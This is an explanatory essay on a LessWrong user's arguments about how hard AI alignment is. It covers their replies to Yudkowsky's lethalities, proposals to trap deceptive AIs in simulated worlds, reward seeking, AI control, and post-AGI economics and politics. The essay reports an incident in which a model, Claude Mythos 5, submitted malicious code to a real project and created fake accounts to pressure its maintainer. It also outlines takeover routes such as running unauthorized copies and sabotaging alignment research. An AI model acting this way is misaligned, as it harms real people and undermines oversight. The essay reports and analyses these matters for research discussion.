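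In the same thread, Noosphere89 returned to their dispute with Steven Byrnes, who had guessed that the code for compassion might be a few hundred lines long, though nobody knows what those lines are. Noosphere89 now argued that developers don't need to reverse-engineer human social instincts. The mechanisms may be complicated, they said, but developers can reproduce their effects with simpler code and plenty of data, in an AI that starts closer to a blank slate. The essay they linked says that people can work out what a useful brain circuit does and why it is useful, then write their own code for it. This is close to what Byrnes wants to do, except that Noosphere89 expects data to make up for the missing explanation of how the instincts work. So far, the evidence for that is the behaviour of chatbots.

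### Answering the List of Lethalities

Noosphere89 published their fullest statement on 15 September 2024. It answers 18 numbered points from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster.

Lethality 3 is the claim that humanity must align a dangerously intelligent AI on the first critical try, because a failure would kill everyone. Noosphere89 answered that developers could use synthetic data, which they generate instead of collecting, to train an AI in a slightly false world. That world could contain software flaws that don't exist in reality, or laboratories that fill any order for proteins. A treacherous AI would try to exploit these and expose itself, and its developers could try again, so they would get many attempts in simulation instead of one in the real world.

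Commenters doubted that the AI would be fooled. One pointed out that it could check the history it was given for traces of its own past advice, and that newly coined words would reveal the date. A model good enough to work in the real world should also be good at recognizing a fake one. Noosphere89 replied that real data might make up only 0.1% of what the model sees and be held back until the end of training. Noosphere89 later said they were less confident, since censoring the data might be hard in practice.

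This plan is also hard to reconcile with the argument from language models, which learned human values by reading an enormous amount of real human writing. An AI that has read that much will know about simulated worlds and traps. Keeping an AI ignorant of them would mean teaching it values from other material, which nobody has shown to work as well.

Another commenter called the plan "Much easier said than done my friend", arguing that companies racing each other would not take the trouble. Noosphere89 conceded much of this, putting the chance of successful alignment at 20% to 50% if the labs took almost no care, and called that very dangerous. They still believed the remaining work was engineering and needed no new insights.

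Yudkowsky's lethalities 6 and 11 concern a "pivotal act", some drastic step that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. Noosphere89 thought such an act unnecessary, because technology need not favour attackers so heavily and alignment was getting easier. A commenter read Yudkowsky differently, as arguing that safety requires going slowly, so somebody must stop the developers who don't. Noosphere89 found this reading plausible and agreed that a maximum-speed race would be bad.

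Noosphere89 responded to the comparison of AGI with a nuclear core by saying that neural networks are robust. They quoted JDP, who noted that when researchers remove earlier parts of a network, later parts can correct the errors. A commenter replied that a robust AI may be *more* dangerous, because the worry was about a system that works well and becomes an adversary, which grows more plausible as systems become competent. Noosphere89 agreed that stupid failures would become less likely.

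The centre of the post is its answer to lethalities 10, 21 and 22, which say in different ways that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment. Noosphere89 expected the reverse. Their reasons came from beren.io, the site behind their infohazard linkpost:

- An AI unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad, but one unsure how to achieve something has to explore.
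- Judging is easier than producing, as checking a proof is easier than finding one.
- People seldom fail because they mistake bad outcomes for good ones, and often because they can't bring the good ones about.
- Small children know what they want long before they can get it.

The last comparison is weak because children know what they themselves want, while alignment requires a system to want what somebody else wants. The other comparisons concern judgment, and a system that judges outcomes well may not act on its judgments. When asked to clarify, Noosphere89 said that getting an AI to value what people value is easier than building one that can fully automate research. The commenter accepted that GPT-4 understood honesty and niceness, but said the hard part was building a powerful agent whose goals were those concepts and no others.

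Noosphere89 proposed creating large datasets about human values, having a reward model pick out the best examples, and training the AI on them before it "can start to conceive of deceptive alignment". The commenter asked how anyone would measure when an AI reaches that point. The proposal depends on the answer, because an AI that can already deceive might learn from the examples what its trainers want to hear without adopting the values.

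Lethalities 15 to 17 say that fast progress may break alignment and that training doesn't reliably give a system the chosen goal. Noosphere89 replied that developers control the data and can give far denser feedback than evolution did. A commenter estimated evolution's feedback cycle at 50 years, roughly the time it takes to have grandchildren, against five months for a large training run. That is a factor of only about a hundred, and AIs think faster than people. Noosphere89 answered that failures like birth control took 10,000 to 300,000 years to appear. But the density of feedback depends on how often corrections arrive, not on how long a failure takes to appear.

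Yudkowsky argues in lethalities 18 and 19 that a system may learn to care about appearances instead of the world, because training can reward only what its makers observe. Noosphere89 thought that language and images would connect an AI's goals to real things. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which revisits Yudkowsky's list, wrote that no publicly known technique gives good reason to expect such a connection. The commenter pointed to current models that seek the appearance of success, the kind of failure Yudkowsky had in mind.

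In response to lethalities 23 and 24, Noosphere89 proposed a different alignment target, an AI that follows instructions and whose goal is to serve someone else's. Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction and shutdown, is unnatural for any goal-directed mind. He compares instilling it to teaching a calculator that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. He thinks the alternative, an AI that pursues what humanity would want on ideal reflection, is too complicated for a first attempt. Noosphere89 doubted that such an ideal exists. A sympathetic commenter also preferred an instruction-following AI, and thought it was a safer first project than giving an AI human values.

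Noosphere89 disagreed with lethality 25, that nobody knows what happens inside networks, but granted that the field has "lots of work to do". On 28 and 29, they held that people can check a smarter AI's work without considering every option it considered. This is true of a formal proof, but less clearly so of a business plan or a piece of alignment research. On 32, they thought that words are a good guide to thought, though they worried a little that reinforcement learning could separate the two. They also attacked lethality 39, in which Yudkowsky says he worked this out with "the null string as input", arguing that nobody can learn from no data. Yudkowsky seems to have meant only that he didn't wait for someone else to persuade him.

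The post ends with the claim that meeting Yudkowsky's standard for success, a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, "is already done". One reader answered with Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible you may be mistaken" and said the arguments were too weak to justify building an AGI. Noosphere89 agreed, but still thought the evidence was enough to rule out the models of doom from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They did not put the chance of extinction below 0.1% to 1%, partly because labs might be careless.

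The post keeps the October 2023 claims that evolution is a poor guide, that developers have unusual control over an AI and that the pull toward power is weak, but it drops the near-certainty. It also relies less on gradient descent to remove hidden goals and more on teaching good goals before bad ones can form. The earlier post called the security mindset misleading, yet the later one begins with a proposal to set traps for a deceptive AI, which fits that mindset.

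### Chess, o1 and the density of feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Dense feedback gives the system information at most steps of a task, so the trainer can influence how it proceeds, while sparse feedback gives a reward only at the last step. A chess program that learns only from wins and losses is never taught to protect its queen, but it learns to do so because queens help it win, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

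Noosphere89 told the alignment researcher Abram Demski that two lessons from language models would carry over to many future designs: developers can steer an AI with data, and their feedback is much denser than evolution's, which weakens instrumental convergence. Demski thought that what little safety people had came mostly from models imitating human language. He accepted that very dense feedback might avoid the problem, "but we're moving away from the regime where such dense feedback is available".

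His example was o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained to reason at length before answering. Developers could go further and reward such a model only for a complete formal proof, a won text game or a correct prediction of what code will print. Noosphere89 turned out to mean something far sparser by "sparse" than Demski did. Demski's scale ran from chatbots trained on human ratings to chess at the sparse end, and on that scale o1 was moving toward chess.

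Noosphere89 replied that chess programs have been superhuman for years without trying to take over anything, and expected real-world training to produce some instrumental convergence, but not enough to make AIs disempower people by default. Demski answered that chess is a closed world in which a program can seek power only over the pieces. Language models deal with the real world, where a chess-like skill at getting results would be more worrying. Chess programs are therefore weak evidence about how an agent with a bank account or an internet connection would behave.

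Two shorter exchanges are about what alignment has to achieve. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that an AI needs much better values to be safe outside text. Noosphere89 thought that following instructions would remove most of that need. Krueger agreed that some systems, such as a program that reads handwritten digits, need no values at all, and that a slightly wrong goal can be safe. But he thought the standard rises as a system acts more independently, and that an AI working with images is more likely to find some strange input that satisfies its goal and horrifies its users.

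Noosphere89 and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, disagreed over whether AIs doing science would come to seek power without limit, since power helps with research. Noosphere89 was skeptical, and Hobbhahn conceded that this was a weak part of his post. Hobbhahn had shifted some of his concern to "chaotic catastrophes", in which events move quickly, nobody understands how models form goals, and the research itself changes them. Noosphere89's doubts about power-seeking do little to address that concern.

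In October 2024, Noosphere89 asked a related question on the forum in *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner had argued that reward usually shapes a system's habits without becoming its goal. The fullest answer describes two networks choosing between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The simple network learns to choose the left lever and keeps choosing it after the reward moves to the right. The other network receives its reward history as input, and after about five failures it switches to the right lever without any change to its parameters. The same training method had produced a procedure for pursuing reward inside the second network.

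Noosphere89 recognized that their question mattered for their own argument. If a capable AI pursues the reward itself, developers must secure the reward against tampering, because optimization "amplifies problems and solutions". Dense feedback would then give the AI more chances to exploit any mistake.

Noosphere89 later made a partial concession about training too. In an undated comment stored by April 2026, they wrote that reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, had not much influenced the leading models of 2025. But a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues had shown that it can sometimes create new abilities, and Noosphere89 expected it to shape the models of 2026 and especially 2027 much more, "on both capabilities and alignment". Demski had pointed to this shift, which weakens the argument from language models because checking only the answer provides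 no data about kindness.

### From knowing to acting

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, accidentally tested whether a model that knows an action is wrong will avoid it. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The usual cyber safeguards were off and internet access was on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

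Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

Noosphere89 was right that such a model can recognize harm. But their argument also needs that recognition to stop the model from causing harm, which it did not reliably do. The exercise also resembles Demski's sparse tasks, because success depends on getting the data at the end. Nobody has shown, however, that training on such tasks caused the attacks.

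The incident is also a problem for the idea of using simulated worlds. Noosphere89 hoped that an AI unable to tell a test from reality would have to behave well in both. Mythos 5 instead used its uncertainty as an excuse to attack real people, frequently reasoning that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications invalid.

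## Why easier alignment would not be enough: economics, oversight and politics

Most of Noosphere89's optimism is about whether developers can give an AI the goals they choose. By September 2025, Noosphere89 had also considered what happens to everyone else once machines can do all the work, and was less optimistic about that. The argument is in the first entry on the stored shortform page.

### Ten thousand owners

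Capitalism works today without people caring much about strangers. A baker feeds people because they pay, and they can pay because somebody wants their labour. Noosphere89 thought this arrangement could fail once AI makes labour much easier to expand than capital. Human workers might then add nothing to a company, or even make it run worse. Breaking many of the rules that help people survive could become profitable, and nobody could punish an unaligned AI that had its own robot armies and workforce. Noosphere89 concluded that a good future needs AIs that value people even when people are of no use to them.

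If a machine can make a part for c dollars, no employer will pay a person who makes q parts an hour more than q × c dollars an hour. At ten parts an hour and one cent a part, the wage is at most ten cents an hour. Both sides may still gain from the trade, but nobody can live on that wage. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares people in this position to horses, whose work is not always worth the cost of their hay.

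Matthew Barnett, whose post on language models Noosphere89 had cited to support their optimism, disagrees. He also expects people to become economically obsolete, but he expects this to happen peacefully and leave them time to secure a comfortable retirement. He argues that war usually costs more than trade, which is why strong countries mostly leave weak ones alone. This argument holds as long as the weaker side can do some damage or has something to sell, and Noosphere89 expected people to lose both.

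The entry's main example comes from *The benevolence of the butcher*, a post by the LessWrong user dr_s that was online by April 2023. In it, about 10,000 people own all the AIs and robots, trade the products among themselves and "leave everyone else to fend for themselves". Dr_s argues that earlier machines multiplied the value of labour and so still needed workers, but if labour is worth nothing, "a thousand times zero is zero". Strikes would be pointless because nobody would want the labour, and so would revolts, because robot soldiers never change sides. Owners today also depend on human talent that they can't simply buy, though they could if it came as software. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives the example of Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet fell far behind.

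Noosphere89's argument is weakest where it moves from markets to alignment. They may be right that wages and boycotts would stop protecting people, but governments protect people too, and the entry hardly considers them. A commenter on dr_s's post had already proposed that states tax or own the automated capital and give the proceeds to citizens. States collect taxes by force, so this would not depend on the owners' kindness, and voters would keep their formal power. The reply was that states and companies restrain themselves because they need people, and that once they no longer do, the institutions would last for a while out of inertia and then decay. The commenter doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive 60% of national income rather than none.

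Neither of them could point to a democracy in which labour is worthless. Another commenter mentioned tyrannies that live by selling natural resources and can do without most of their people, which is some evidence for dr_s. But an established democracy would already have elections, courts and civilian control of the army. Noosphere89 took the gloomier view, predicting in early 2025 that once wages fell below what a person needs to live on, dictatorships and plutocracies would become viable again and might overtake democracies. A year later, though, they approvingly quoted Alex Armlovich's argument that automation would not cause an economic "doom loop", partly because governments can redistribute income when consumption stalls. Armlovich was writing about a slump, but the shortform entry doesn't consider redistribution at all.

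*All Watched Over* (July 2026) objects to the premise that markets will push people to hand control to AIs. The essay points out that the economy is ultimately about what humans value, and that people can choose to give up some efficiency for safety and autonomy. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the outcome is inevitable, but it doesn't help much with dr_s's example, where the economy still serves human values, though only those of 10,000 people.

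Those owners' machines do exactly what they are told, so they are aligned in the usual sense of the word. *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* argues more generally that people would probably use aligned AIs to increase their own consumption, most of which is selfish. Noosphere89 saw that ordinary alignment would not be enough and wanted AIs that behave more like "fictional benevolent angels" than like people dealing with one another. They thought there was a realistic chance of building such AIs if the work started soon.

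Noosphere89 did not explain why the owners would build such an AI, since it would sometimes have to put strangers ahead of its customers. This target also differs from the one they defended in September 2024, an AI that follows instructions, which the 10,000 owners would be very happy to have.

### Preschoolers and a million Einsteins

A more ambitious target requires more research, and Noosphere89 hoped that AIs would do much of it. A commenter who agreed with about 90% of Noosphere89's writing thought this plan had its steps in the wrong order. If AIs did the equivalent of decades of alignment research, people would have to check whether the results were correct, mistaken or deceptive, and they could trust the AIs' own assessment only if they had already solved alignment. The commenter compared the human checkers to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins, and said they might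 need years to verify a single breakthrough.

Noosphere89 answered that AI control might break the circle for systems within a limited range of ability. Otherwise, they admitted, the AIs would need a baseline of alignment from the start, which Noosphere89 thought likely by default. They also pointed to a comment by Seth Herd, another LessWrong writer, who has argued elsewhere that an AI that follows instructions could help people improve its alignment as it grows toward superintelligence. The objector wrote that Herd had "really clearly outlined the strategy" and that they now saw what they had missed.

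The plan is less circular than the objector first thought, because alignment comes in degrees. An AI that is only somewhat trustworthy, and not much smarter than its supervisors, could do useful work that they can check, and that work could help make the next system more trustworthy. But mistakes can accumulate. If each new generation had an independent 95% chance of staying aligned, the chance that ten in a row would stay aligned is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Noosphere89's reply also relies on their belief that alignment is fairly easy by default, which many of the plan's critics do not share.

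One such critic, the user kman, had argued with Noosphere89 about this in early 2025. Noosphere89 thought that preparing to automate safety research was probably the most valuable way to reduce existential risk, if it worked. By comparison, they thought efforts to raise human intelligence would add at most 300 to 500 alignment researchers in 15 to 25 years. Kman thought that people without such enhancement had less than a 10% chance of aligning a superintelligence in time, and that if they did succeed, it would not be because AIs had done it for them. In kman's view, AIs might run particular experiments, but somebody would still have to understand in detail how the outcome was being steered.

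### Too late to pause

Slower progress would give the human checkers more time. But in March 2025, Noosphere89 endorsed a version of the objection that "pausing now is too late". They doubted many people would believe AI was powerful enough to need governing until massive job losses had occurred, and by then humanity would be well past the point where it could control AI. Around the same time, they warned that the new American administration was unwilling to consider even light regulation, so safety advocates would have to ask for very little.

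That spring they also explained why they did not support PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. They thought its strategy required both that alignment be hard and that there be warning shots, failures alarming enough to change policy but not yet fatal. They considered this combination unlikely. An AI that wanted power would probably not begin by killing people, because it would do better to run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company that developed it, sabotage the alignment research and take over the company's computers. The public might not notice any of this. Noosphere89 still thought PauseAI did some good, but much less than its supporters believed.

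If there were a 30% chance that alignment is hard, and a 20% chance of an effective warning in that case, PauseAI's strategy would fit only 6% of possible futures. These figures are only an illustration, since Noosphere89 gave none. But the 20% isn't fixed. *Explaining the Joke*, a defence of pausing, argues that how society reacts to a warning shot depends on the narratives and policies people have already prepared. A campaign that looks useless before an accident may be why people know what to do afterwards. The misconduct of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 also shows that an AI can do something alarming, and get caught, long before it could take over anything. Noosphere89 may still prove right to doubt that such cases will change policy.

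By April 2026, Noosphere89 was more favorable to restrictions, writing that anyone who believes superhuman AI can't be made safe without drastic restraint should consider bans on data centers a net benefit. They argued that bans would also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need large computers to find and benefit from better ones. They cited estimates that moving from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of about 20,000 times. Two points are weak evidence for so large an extrapolation, but the direction of the trend supports their argument. They added that even a late pause would slow an AI takeoff. This doesn't contradict their 2025 comments, which were mostly about whether a pause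 was politically possible in time.

### An obedient AI and its foolish owner

By February 2025, Noosphere89 had also discussed politics with Steven Byrnes. Byrnes had written that even AIs that solve the technical problems people give them at a superhuman level would not be enough to avoid extinction and reach a good future. Noosphere89 suggested using instruction-following AIs to run a campaign of persuasion. Byrnes replied that this assumes the people giving the instructions are "especially wise and foresighted" and want to spread those habits to others. He hoped they would be, but saw no reason to count on it.

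Byrnes half-jokingly calls this a law of conservation of wisdom. Telling an AI to be truthful may not help people who don't want to hear the truth, particularly on questions whose answers nobody can quickly check. They may reward the answers they like during training, and they can later decide that the AI is unreliable on exactly the subjects where it disagrees with them. A company whose AI flatters customers may also win business from one whose AI tells them hard truths.

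This is too strong as a general rule, since people do accept unwelcome advice from doctors, whose profession has a record they can judge. But Byrnes's examples of questions with no quick check include whether an alignment method will still work on a superintelligence, which is what Noosphere89 wanted AIs to find out. A company in a hurry could ask its AI whether the next model is safe, get a yes, and not want to question the answer.

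Herd answered that only a few people would control the most powerful systems, and they would at least be smarter and less impulsive than the average person. He admitted that this might not be good enough. His answer is also hard to reconcile with dr_s's example, in which control by a few is the whole problem.

### Easier alignment, less competent people

The latest comments in the record come from a copy of Noosphere89's profile page stored on 3 April 2026, which doesn't date them individually. In one, Noosphere89 responded to a question about how alignment is going by saying that the problem "has gotten easier", but that people have become less competent and won't accept much expense to make AI safe. Noosphere89 said the problem was easier because people had lowered the target. On this view, it may be enough to keep the first AIs that are both massively useful and dangerous from taking over,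 even if they are poorly aligned, and nobody needs to align a superintelligence at the limits of technology straight away.

This makes the next few years look more manageable, but it only postpones the original problem. Noosphere89 still found the task daunting and thought companies and governments were becoming more reckless. Noosphere89 also worried about new designs. An AI that reasoned in numbers instead of words would be harder to supervise, and one that kept learning after release could change in ways its developers had not tested.

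Others are also both relieved and worried. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that the field is perhaps 10% to 20% of the way to a solution and won't finish in time on its current course, though its author now fears doom less because of how language models turned out. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected, but he still puts existential risk at no less than 5%.

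Noosphere89's own forecast assumes that AI can automate all of AI research and development. They expected "half-baked" precautions and a messy transition with many mistakes, but thought humanity would survive in the end, thanks to measures that require few resources, such as giving AIs some of what they want. They also expected humanity to take on a terrifying amount of risk along the way, for example a 1% to 5% chance of AI takeover, "or even 10-90%".

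A range of 1% to 90% is so wide that it is barely a forecast. The odds at the two ends, 1 to 99 and 9 to 1, differ by a factor of almost 900. Somebody who believed the lower figure might reasonably argue about whether the benefits of AI were worth the danger, but at 90% there would be nothing to argue about. The higher figure is also hard to reconcile with expecting to survive, unless the victorious AIs let people live.

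The numbers make more sense as risks in different possible situations. If half of those situations carried a 5% risk and the other half 60%, the overall chance of takeover would be about 33%, and survival would still be more likely. But Noosphere89 didn't say how likely each situation was, so readers can't combine the numbers into a single estimate. The lowest figure, 1%, is 100,000 times the chance of failure they had allowed in October 2023, though the two predictions concern somewhat different outcomes.

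### Money for extinction, and life after it fails to happen

Yet on the same profile page, Noosphere89 called AI extinction risk "way overfunded" compared with work on better futures, which tries to improve what happens if humanity survives. They were writing as a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the distant future. They also thought that preventing disasters that destroy civilization without killing everyone, such as wars and engineered diseases, was more important in practice than preventing extinction, and probably deserved more money than current AI safety.

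They argued against "maxipok", the rule of maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity. The rule makes sense if nearly all futures are either wonderful or worthless. Noosphere89 thought most would fall in between, and preferred to spread effort over any decision that could change the value of the future by at least 0.1%.

Let p be the chance of surviving with control of the future, and V the average value of the futures that follow, as a fraction of the best possible. The expected value is p × V. With p at 95% and V at 30%, removing all remaining risk adds 1.5 percentage points to the expected value, while raising V to 40% adds 9.5. With p at 50%, removing the risk adds 15 points, while raising V to 40% adds 5. So the case for moving money depends heavily on where in the 1% to 90% range the risk lies. It also depends on what an extra dollar can achieve, and Noosphere89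 offered no figures for that.

The philosopher William MacAskill has been working on better futures at the research group Forethought. One of the main ideas in his interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, was that shaping the character of AIs is the most underrated way to improve the future. Noosphere89's angels would need both better-futures work and alignment work, and on this view the two overlap a good deal, because research into giving an AI a good character is also alignment research.

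Noosphere89's unattractive picture of a future in which AI runs the economy and politics draws on the historian Ian Morris, who argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that a society's values follow from how it obtains energy. In Morris's account, farming societies accepted the "Old Deal", in which some people command and the rest obey. Noosphere89 expected this to return in a far more extreme form, with the gap between rich and poor closer to that between gods and mortals. Poor countries would no longer be able to catch up by working, the rich could buy land and defend it with robots, and rulers might eventually alter their citizens' minds so that they approved of the arrangement. However, Noosphere89 expected inequality between the sexes to keep shrinking, because sex would no longer affect anyone's economic usefulness.

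The claim that people will accept all this is more doubtful than the claim that it could happen. In another comment, Noosphere89 guessed that at most 25% to 30% of people neither dream of absolute power nor want a dictator to solve their problems. They cited no survey and said some of their reasons were too political to discuss on LessWrong. Many people find politics tiresome, but that doesn't mean they want to live under a dictator.

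The more serious part of the forecast doesn't depend on what people want. Every ruler has depended on other people, such as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Noosphere89 expected AI to end this dependence, "at least assuming alignment is solved", since a ruler with obedient machines would not need anyone's consent.
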